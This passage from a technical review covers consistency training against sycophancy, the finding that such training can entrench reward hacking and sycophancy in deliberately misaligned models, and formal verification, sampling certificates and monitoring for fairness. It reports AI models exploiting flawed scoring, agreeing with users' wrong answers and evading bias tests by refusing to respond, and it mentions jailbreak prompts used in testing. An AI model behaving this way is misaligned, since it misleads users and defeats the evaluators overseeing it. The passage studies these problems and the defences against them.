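Even a model that ignored the user completely wouldn't score 100%, because some of its own mistakes would match the user's. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of clean questions wrong. If its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would pick the user's option 13% of the time by chance, so full invariance would give a score of about 87%, close to the 86% from overwriting its activations. BCT raised the score from 49% to 62%, about a third of the way to 87%. The same calculation for the other models suggests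 that BCT removed between 30% and 45% of the cue's influence.

BCT and ACT seemed to change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely lowered BCT's loss.

### When the model's own answers are the problem

Irpan and colleagues note that these methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines what happens when it doesn't. Africa and Mani started with 108 models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways. Some exploited flaws in how a task was scored (reward hacking). Others behaved badly in general after training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice (emergent misalignment). A third group relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and a fourth agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic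 problems.

Besides BCT and ACT, Africa and Mani tested five methods in which a model generates its own training examples. These methods choose among several responses (by the model's own confidence or another model's ranking), keep responses that agree across answer formats, have the model revise a draft, or have it grade its own response. The table shows how often training reduced each fault across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points under ACT and BCT.

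| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually made reward hacking rarer and sycophancy more common. For BCT alone, the evidence that sycophancy increased is weak, because it decreased in 7 of the 20 runs.

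Africa and Mani prove that generating k responses and keeping the one with the highest score increases misalignment if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be misaligned, and the increase grows with k. If higher-scoring responses are less likely to be misaligned, selection reduces misalignment. For example, suppose half of a model's responses score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring ones and 20% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A single random response is sycophantic 40% of the time. The best of three scores high 7/8 of the time, so it is sycophantic 55% of the time.

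The condition is correct but doesn't explain most of the results. The share of misaligned responses usually varied by less than ten points between low and high scores, so selection should have made little difference. In tests on reward hacking, training on one unselected response worked about as well as training on selected responses, or better. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause of the results is probably the shift from the model's ordinary responses to the ones the method generates as training data. Sycophancy may be an exception, because fine-tuning on the model's single most likely response changed it by only −0.7 points, compared with +4.2 for selection by confidence and +7.8 for revising drafts.

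They also suggest that consistency training reinforces stable faults and suppresses brittle ones. A simplified version of the method that compares answer formats shows how this could happen. Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of its responses in each of two formats, independently, and we train only on pairs of responses that match. It misbehaves in both formats 36% of the time and in neither 16% of the time, so 69% of the training examples show the fault. If it misbehaves 60% of the time in one format but only 20% in the other, the share falls to 27%.

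BCT instead moves the rate of a fault on cued prompts towards its rate on clean ones. If the fault appears in 90% of responses to both, there is no difference for BCT to reduce, so the fault remains. BCT would make it more common only if the fault were more frequent on clean prompts than on cued ones, or if training had some side effect.

Africa and Mani explain the difference between their results and Irpan's by saying that their models often behaved sycophantically on clean prompts too. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their example of a clean prompt, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. The direct evidence for stability is also weak. Two models of different sizes gave much more similar responses when they were sycophantic than when they were reward hacking, but this compares two models rather than one model across prompts.

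The danger also depends on the model's earlier training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but fell by 0.2 points in the versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. This effect is therefore less of a risk for developers who apply consistency training after instruction training.

### Right cues and wrong cues

The studies by Irpan and Imran tested models only with cues for wrong answers, so a model could do well by ignoring its user altogether. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested cues for right answers. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with all four methods, two of which (AttCT and RMCT) Gupta had worked on, using the same 1,213 questions. Every training cue was a suggested answer placed before the question, and 239 of the suggestions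 were correct.

Gupta and colleagues measured two rates. Harmful-cue following is the share of questions that the model gets right on its own but answers with the user's wrong option when the user suggests it. Helpful-cue following is the share that it gets wrong on its own but right when the user suggests the correct option. They counted a method as selective if it lowered the helpful rate by no more than half as much as the harmful rate.

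No method came close. The helpful drop was 1.10 to 1.32 times the harmful drop on Gemma, and 1.24 to 1.36 times on Llama for every method except BCT. On Llama, BCT had a ratio of 3.55 because it barely reduced harmful-cue following on average across cue positions. The researchers also took questions the model got wrong on its own and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. The two kinds of cue lost about the same influence, with differences of −2 to +7 percentage points.

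All four training losses are lowest for a model whose answer doesn't depend on the cue, and such a model must treat right and wrong cues alike. Even when the cue was right, BCT's target contradicted it on 144 of the 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

The effect also depended on where the cue was in the prompt. The table shows results for Llama in percentage points. The last two columns show how much smaller a method's effect was when the cue came later. For example, if a method removes 90% of harmful-cue following for cues before the question and 10% for cues at the end, the last column shows 80.

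| Method | Fall in harmful-cue following, trained cue | Fall, other kinds of cue | Loss of effect, cue just after the options | Loss of effect, cue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20.4 | 0.05 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| ACT | 31.8 | 9.5 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
| AttCT | 28.0 | 7.3 | 84.6 | 86.6 |
| RMCT | 51.3 | 23.3 | 22.7 | 35.8 |

RMCT looks best here, but its results on Gemma were weaker. At first, every training run collapsed to a single answer, which the reward permits because a model that always gives the same answer is consistent. At a lower learning rate, training did not collapse, but the model still answered D to 54% of clean questions. A model that favours D will resist cues for other letters even if it has not learned to ignore the user's opinion. On a stricter count that corrects for this, RMCT removed only 18% of harmful-cue following when the cue came just after the options, compared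 with 36% for BCT.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether training had removed the mechanism behind cue following, using a group of attention heads identified in earlier work. Some of these heads attend from the answer position to the cued letter, and others pass its influence on to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The heads were therefore still carrying the cue's influence. For ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers, which may reduce how much of that influence reaches these heads.

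They also tried changing BCT's training data. "Bayes-BCT" shifted the targets towards the user's suggestion, as if the user were right with a given probability. "Gold-gated" BCT used the answer key to keep the model's correct answers and to correct its wrong ones only where the cue was right. Models trained with either variant followed helpful cues more often than models trained with BCT, but they also followed harmful cues more often. Putting training cues in all four positions made BCT work on cues at the end of the prompt, though on Llama it halved the effect on cues at the front.

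Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched. The table lists the other 13. Response-only BCT computes the loss only on the answer, and self-training uses BCT's targets without the cue.

| Model | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Every method at least halves following of the trained cue | AttCT fell just short |
| Gemma | BCT carries over best to other kinds of cue | RMCT did, by 13.9 points |
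| Gemma | ACT and AttCT cut the heads' attention to the trained cue by at least 30% | 11% to 14% |
| Gemma | Bayes-BCT keeps at least half of BCT's harmful drop with at most half of its helpful drop | It didn't; helpful drop 1.45 times the harmful one |
| Gemma | Gold-gated BCT does the same | It didn't; 1.06 times |
| Gemma | Every method loses at least a quarter of its gain after harmless fine-tuning | BCT lost 19% |
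| Gemma | Response-only BCT works over 30 points less well at the end than at the front | The difference was smaller |
| Gemma | Response-only BCT scores at least 55% on MMLU | Slightly less |
| Gemma | Self-training achieves less than half of BCT's reduction | About two thirds |
| Llama | Every method works at least 30 points less well after the options | RMCT lost only 22.7 |
| Llama | RMCT collapses to one letter at its published learning rate | It didn't |
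| Llama | BCT loses a smaller share of its gain to harmless fine-tuning than ACT and AttCT | It lost a larger share |
| Llama | Layers after the cue-carrying heads account for under 15% of the change | 25% for BCT |

Several of these misses are within the margin of error, and none of them reverses the finding about right and wrong cues. The self-training result matters most for BCT, because on Gemma much of BCT's benefit came from fine-tuning the model on its own answers, without any cue to ignore. Both models are also small and had to answer with a single letter, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering.

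### How firmly the model held its answer

All these studies count changed answers, which depend on two things: how strongly the cue pushes the model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the two. They define the model's lead as

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

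and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial lead.

Suppose a user's suggestion raises the log-odds of the suggested answer over the model's own answer by 1.5. A model that initially gives its own answer a 50% chance and the suggested one 30% switches, because its own answer leads by only ln(50/30) ≈ 0.51. A model that starts at 90% and 5% keeps its answer, because its lead is ln(90/5) ≈ 2.89. The user's opinion moves both models by the same amount, even though the second looks less sycophantic.

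Yao and colleagues measured this in 13 model versions from five families, ranging from base models to released assistants. Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times as large but usually changed accuracy by only a few points. Assistants therefore often switched answers less than their base models did, even though the user's opinion pushed them at least as much. The larger leads also made assistants less likely to drop a wrong answer when a user tried to correct it.

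After consistency training, a model may likewise change its answer less often because of a weaker push or a larger lead, but only a weaker push means that it gives the cue less weight. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by measuring the shift in log-odds, as Yao's push does. By that measure, the influence of helpful cues placed before the options still fell at least 82% as much as that of harmful ones, so larger leads alone don't explain their main finding.

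Firmness also matters less once a conversation is under way. When the user put "I think the answer is X" in the prompt, assistants switched from a correct answer on between 12% and 52% of questions. When the user said it after the model had answered, they switched on between 61% and 100%, and most gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loose ones. Opinions in the prompt also influenced base models, but these models mostly kept their answers when a user only objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models gave in to that objection only after later training. Irpan and Gupta trained with the opinion and the question in the same message, so their methods did not directly train models to resist objections raised after they had answered.

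### The cost when the user may be right

Whether ignoring users' opinions makes a model more accurate depends on how often the users are right. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right on its own, and every user suggests an answer. Before training, the model follows harmful cues 50% of the time and helpful cues 60% of the time. Consistency training lowers both rates to 10%. A selective method would lower the harmful rate to 10% and leave the helpful rate at 60%. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

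| Users who are right | Before training | After consistency training | After selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 65% | 68% |
| 50% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
| 80% | 77% | 71% | 83% |

In this example, consistency training helps when users are right less than about 65% of the time and hurts when they are right more often. In Gupta's training data, users were right 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options, so the model lost very little by ignoring them. A doctor who asks a model about a diagnosis is presumably right much more often.

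A selective model doesn't have to know whether the user is right. If it was going to get a question wrong anyway, following a wrong suggestion costs no accuracy. It only has to give way where it is unsure and hold firm where it has good reason to be confident. (Such a model would fail Gupta's comparison of two cues on the same question, since it would follow both, but it could pass the comparison of helpful and harmful drops.)

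Bayes-BCT is based on Bayes' rule, which gives the weight a suggestion deserves. Suppose a model gives four options chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the user suggests the second. If users are right 70% of the time and otherwise pick each wrong option equally often, the second option now has a 75% chance of being right and the first only 14%. An invariant model would still choose the first. But if the model had started out 97% sure of the first option, with 1% for each of the others, it should still be 92% sure after hearing the suggestion. These calculations assume that the model's probabilities are accurate and that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. The first assumption is doubtful, because later training makes models more confident without making them much more accurate.

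Training a model to ignore a cue has an even greater drawback when the cue contains reasons. Imran and colleagues trained their models to disregard an argument for a wrong option. If the argument had been good, a model that ignored it would have violated counterfactual consistency, the requirement that answers change when the evidence does. One remedy is to reward correct answers while varying whether the cue is right. Wang and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta and colleagues, did this with cues that were right half the time and found that their models still performed well when the cue was right.

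That remedy needs an answer key, which the startup question doesn't have. The user's "I think I should invest" might be a guess that the model should ignore, or it might show how much risk the user is willing to take, which good advice should reflect.

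## Guaranteeing a requirement that spans several runs

The training methods in the last section weakened the influence of a user's opinion but did not remove it. Someone who deploys a model to give medical or financial advice may want a firmer assurance, and reading the logs doesn't provide one. Suppose an auditor reads a conversation in which a model advised Brian to invest in the startup. The advice is reasonable, but the log doesn't show what the model would have told Ashley. To find out, the auditor must send the same request under Ashley's name or search the other logs for one where someone already has.

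Nobody can run every related prompt. A developer can instead build the system so that the requirement cannot fail, prove that it holds for every input, or test a random sample and estimate an upper limit on how often it fails. After release, a monitor can check users' conversations for violations.

### Keeping the irrelevant part away from the model

If software removes the user's name from a prompt before the model reads it, the name cannot affect the answer. Let g(x) be the text that the model receives when a user sends x. The model's response then has the distribution p(y | g(x)), so

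if g(x) = g(x′), then x and x′ have the same distribution over responses.

This holds for any model, however large or badly trained, and needs no testing. The two answers also match if decoding is deterministic, but with sampling, two users can still get different advice by chance.

A related requirement in Finkbeiner's survey is noninference, which holds if replacing every secret input with a dummy value leaves the observable behaviour unchanged. A chatbot's software could replace every name with a dummy such as "the user", then put the real name back into the greeting once the model has written its reply.

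In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) consider a fairness rule that requires the same decision for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. They call the rule overly simplistic because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the model, which doesn't ensure fairness in the real world. Other text can reveal the same information or have the same effect. Suppose a model simplifies its explanations whenever a user mentions collecting children from school, and 30% of women and 10% of men mention it. The model is then three times as likely to simplify its explanations for a woman as for a man, even if it never sees a name.

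### Rewriting prompts into a standard form

The same approach can produce paraphrase invariance if g is a program that rewrites every prompt into a standard form. For the startup question, the gain wording and the loss wording would both become something like "savings $20,000, stake $8,000, success 60%", so the model could not treat them differently.

The guarantee covers only prompts that the rewriter turns into exactly the same text. If the rewriter produces "success 60%" for one wording and "failure 40%" for the other, the model may answer them differently. A rewriter that turns 90% of a question's wordings into one standard text gives two randomly chosen wordings the same text at least 81% of the time, and the other pairs may have no guarantee. If the rewriter is a language model, it also has to be consistent across wordings, although extracting three numbers is easier than giving consistent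 advice.

A rewriter can also merge prompts that need different answers. If it drops the sentence "I need this money for surgery in March", a user who needs surgery gets the same advice as one who doesn't. A program that turned every prompt into the same text would make the model perfectly invariant, but the model would be useless.

If a program can list all the variants of a prompt, it can produce the same result for each by combining the model's answers to all of them. Suppose a model chooses "invest" 70% of the time when that option comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. If the software always runs both orders and averages the probabilities, the chance of "invest" is 60% whichever order the user wrote. This doubles the computation, and it doesn't work for rewordings, because nobody can list them all.

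Another option is to intervene while the model writes its response. *COFT* (2026) reports that one such method balanced low bias and usefulness better than rewriting the input in neutral terms. On two open models, the method reduced measured bias by 20% to 40% compared with the strongest of four alternatives. Unlike removing a name, this method leaves it uncertain how much bias remains on prompts that were not tested.

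### Proof for every pair of inputs

Verification tools can sometimes prove a requirement from a network's weights, without trying the inputs one by one. Most check small regions around known inputs. For example, a tool might prove that no slight change to a photograph alters the network's label. The original label serves as a reference, so one run on a changed photograph is enough to expose a violation. A global requirement covers all possible inputs and has no fixed reference, so exposing a violation requires comparing runs on two inputs.

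A global requirement that similar inputs always get the same decision is too strong. Suppose a lender's network must give the same decision to any two applicants who are alike except that their incomes differ by at most $100. Applicants with incomes of $20,000 and $20,100 must then get the same decision, as must applicants with $20,100 and $20,200, and so on, so the network would have to ignore income.

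Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid this by allowing the decision to change where the network is unsure. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible class, and its confidence is the highest of these. For a confidence threshold κ, they require that

if x and x′ are related and confidence(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

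For robustness, two inputs are related if every feature differs by no more than a chosen tolerance. For fairness, they must also differ in the sensitive attribute. In the lending example, two applicants who get confident but opposite decisions must now be more than $200 apart. Otherwise, an applicant halfway between them would be within $100 of both and would have to get both decisions.

To check the requirement, Athavale and colleagues use self-composition, which joins two copies of the network into one larger network. An existing verification tool, Marabou, then searches for two related inputs where the network makes a confident decision on the first and a different decision on the second. If Marabou shows that no such pair exists, the requirement holds for every input. Any pair it finds is a possible counterexample.

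They tested networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on public data about credit, income, law students and reoffending. The table shows their fairness results for German Credit, which classifies people as good or bad credit risks, and COMPAS, which concerns defendants' risk of reoffending.

| Data | Sensitive attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | proved fair | 10 seconds |
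| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | proved fair | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proved fair | 171 minutes |

The last proof covers only decisions that the COMPAS network makes with more than 99.9% confidence. A network that is never that confident would pass automatically, as Athavale and colleagues acknowledge.

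A proof at a low threshold can also be less impressive than it looks. With two classes, the higher probability is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes only exact ties. If a network passes the robustness test at that threshold, its decision cannot change as a numeric feature such as income varies, because any change would give two nearly identical applicants different decisions. Athavale and colleagues report that the networks for income and law students were robust "for confidence values above 0.5". If that includes 0.5 itself, those networks ignored the numeric features or gave everyone the same answer.

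### A general recipe, and a mistake in it

Boetius and Leue show how to express many global requirements in a form that existing tools can check. They attach two small, hand-built networks to the copies of the network under test. The first generates the related inputs, and the second reads the inputs and outputs and produces a number that is at least 0 if and only if the requirement holds. The tool then only has to prove that the combined network never outputs a negative number. Boetius and Leue leave experiments for future work.

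One of their examples is monotonicity, the requirement that an output never increase when a certain input does. Suppose the input is a suspect's number of past convictions and the output is a score for granting bail. The first small network takes two suspects and gives the lower number of convictions to one and the higher number to the other. The second subtracts the score of the suspect with more convictions from the score of the suspect with fewer.

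As printed, however, the construction lets the suspects differ in every other respect too. Two suspects with equal records would have to get equal scores, even if one was accused of shoplifting and the other of murder. To fix this, the first network should copy all the other features from one suspect to the other. A tool would have correctly verified the printed requirement, so even with a proof, people still have to check that the formula expresses what its author meant.

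### How far this is from a language model

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues say in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) that verification usually fails for networks with more than 1,000 neurons. A single layer of an ordinary language model has more neurons than that.

The number of possible outputs is another obstacle. Marabou cannot handle softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with an approximation made of straight lines. For n classes, the confidence can be wrong by up to

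(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²,

plus a small term for the straight lines. The formula gives 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five, which is why they limit the method to between two and five. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that may contain 50,000, for which the formula gives 0.99. Since confidence only ranges from 0 to 1, a threshold would be almost meaningless.

The relation between inputs is also harder to state formally for text. A tool can use a formula for "income differs by at most $100" or "the prompts are identical except for the name". Nobody has a comparable formula for "these two questions mean the same thing", so paraphrase invariance would be difficult to verify even with a much faster tool.

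Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for larger models. It replaces the model with a system that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of each input and combines the results. But *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the guarantee applies to the combined system, not the original model, and that running this system takes orders of magnitude more computation.

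### What a clean sample guarantees

Testing a random sample requires no access to the weights. Suppose a tester draws pairs of related prompts, runs both prompts in each pair, and finds that the answers always match. If the true violation rate is r, the chance of n clean pairs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After checking 3,000 pairs without finding a violation, the tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

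| Clean pairs | Violation rate is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

One violation among the 3,000 pairs would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Even 0.1% may be too high for a popular service, since it allows 1,000 mismatches in every million pairs.

The pairs must be independent. If the tester writes 100 pairs for each of 30 questions, and whether the model is consistent depends only on the question, the 3,000 pairs contain no more information than 30 pairs would, and the limit is 9.5%.

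The limit also applies only to the distribution that the pairs came from. Suppose questions about debt make up 1% of the test and 20% of real use. If the model violates the requirement on 10% of debt questions and never on anything else, its overall violation rate is 0.1% in the test but 2% in real use. Someone who deliberately searches for bad pairs can also find them, however rare they are.

### Certificates for bias

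In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of sampling to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. One set of prompts asks the model to complete a sentence about a profession, with either a man or a woman as the subject. They add the same random text to the beginning of both versions, run the model on each separately, and have an automatic detector judge whether the two responses together show bias. For each certificate, they repeat this 50 times and compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a pair of responses is unbiased.

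The added text comes from several distributions, including one of random tokens and one of altered mixtures of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the share of unbiased responses without added text and the average bounds with each kind of added text, over 250 sentences about professions.

| Model | No added text | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
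|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 92% to 100% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92% to 100% | 44% to 67% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92% to 100% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93% to 100% | 92% to 100% |

These models are now old, but the results show how much a certificate depends on the distribution. Mistral-7B has nearly the best possible bounds for random tokens and the worst in the table for jailbreaks. A fixed test can miss this kind of weakness. GPT-4 gave unbiased responses 99.9% of the time when the researchers used their main jailbreak unchanged, and only the altered mixtures exposed its bias.

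The lower bounds of 92% and 93% reflect the sample size more than the models. With 50 clean pairs, the lower end of the interval is 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%, so even a perfect model could not score higher. The table of clean pairs gives 94.2% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while an interval splits it between two. Each certificate takes only a minute or two to produce, so larger samples would be practical.

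The bounds apply to the detector's verdicts, which agreed with people's in only 76% of cases for the sentences about professions. If a detector misses half of all biased pairs, a 0.1% limit on the violations it finds means a 0.2% limit on the real ones. Chaudhary and colleagues also note that some models got high scores by refusing to respond. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework for writing such requirements as short programs, also adds the same random text to both prompts and relies on an external judge for the verdict.

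### Separating an effect from chance

Paired tests have another problem when the model samples its answers, because sampling alone can make two responses differ. *Compared to What?* (2026) objects that many bias benchmarks implicitly attribute any difference between two responses to the demographic attribute.

*Compared to What?* also cites recent work that removes this noise by using the same random draws for both runs. Suppose the software draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each pair, and the model answers "invest" to a wording if u is below its chance of "invest" for that wording. If that chance is 70% for both wordings, the answers always match, but if it is 70% for one and 40% for the other, they differ when u falls between 0.4 and 0.7, which is 30% of the time. A single mismatch therefore proves that the wording changed the probabilities, so the tester can use the limit for clean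 samples for "the same distribution" as well as "the same answer". The tester must control the model's sampling, so the method doesn't work on ordinary logs.

### Watching conversations after release

A monitor checks a system while people use it. Finkbeiner distinguishes two settings. In parallel monitoring, the number of runs is fixed in advance and the monitor reads them side by side. A developer could do this for a language model by running every prompt a second time under a different name and comparing the replies before showing one to the user. This at least doubles the computation needed for each answer, but the check doesn't depend on another user making the same request.

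In sequential monitoring, runs arrive one after another with no limit on their number. The basic algorithm stores every run, pairs each new one with all the earlier ones, and tracks whether any pair is heading for a violation. A thousand conversations form 499,500 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion.

If a requirement doesn't depend on the order of two runs, the monitor can check each pair once instead of twice. If the relation between runs is also transitive, as "has the same meaning" should be, the monitor can compare each new conversation with one earlier example of the same question. For a thousand users who all ask the startup question, that takes 999 comparisons. Other algorithms turn each run into a constraint on later runs, such as "anyone who asks this question must be told to invest", and don't store the run itself.

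Gupta and colleagues built Clemont, a tool that monitors classifiers for robustness and individual fairness. After each decision, Clemont looks for earlier inputs that were close to the new one but got a different decision, and passes them on for people to inspect. Finding one proves that the classifier violates the global requirement. If Clemont finds none, this shows only that the decisions so far contain no violation, which may be because no two inputs were close enough to compare.

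Finding the close inputs takes most of the computation. The simplest method compares the new input with every stored one, so each decision takes longer to check than the last. A faster method divides each feature into intervals as wide as the permitted difference. If ages may differ by up to one year, the monitor compares a 34-year-old only with people whose recorded ages fall in the same or a neighbouring interval. A third method periodically rebuilds a search index of older inputs and checks those added since the last rebuild one by one.

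Checking a decision took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, even for image classifiers with over 350 million parameters and about 150,000 input values per image. The classifier's size makes no difference because the monitor doesn't examine its internals. Memory can be a bigger problem. Laptops with 8 GB were enough for most of the tests, but the largest images required machines with 256 GB. A monitor for individual fairness must store every past decision, whereas one that compares average outcomes between groups needs only a few running totals. For a chatbot, storing every past decision would mean keeping users' private conversations.

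Clemont detected violations in all the experiments except a few on individual fairness. Classifiers trained for robustness had fewer violations, but still a considerable number. Some of the test images were deliberately distorted, so these results don't show how often violations would occur in ordinary use.

Clemont uses another model to represent each image as a list of numbers, and treats two images as similar in content if their lists are close. The same method could find reworded prompts in a chatbot's logs, but Gupta and colleagues tested it only on images. A monitor using it might also raise a false alarm when two prompts differ only in a detail that should change the advice, such as a 60% chance of success instead of 5%.

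It could also miss real violations. Clemont usually reported fewer violations as the image distortions became more severe. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the distorted images were too far from the originals for the monitor to count them as related. A chatbot's monitor might likewise miss the most heavily reworded questions, where the model may be most likely to change its answer.
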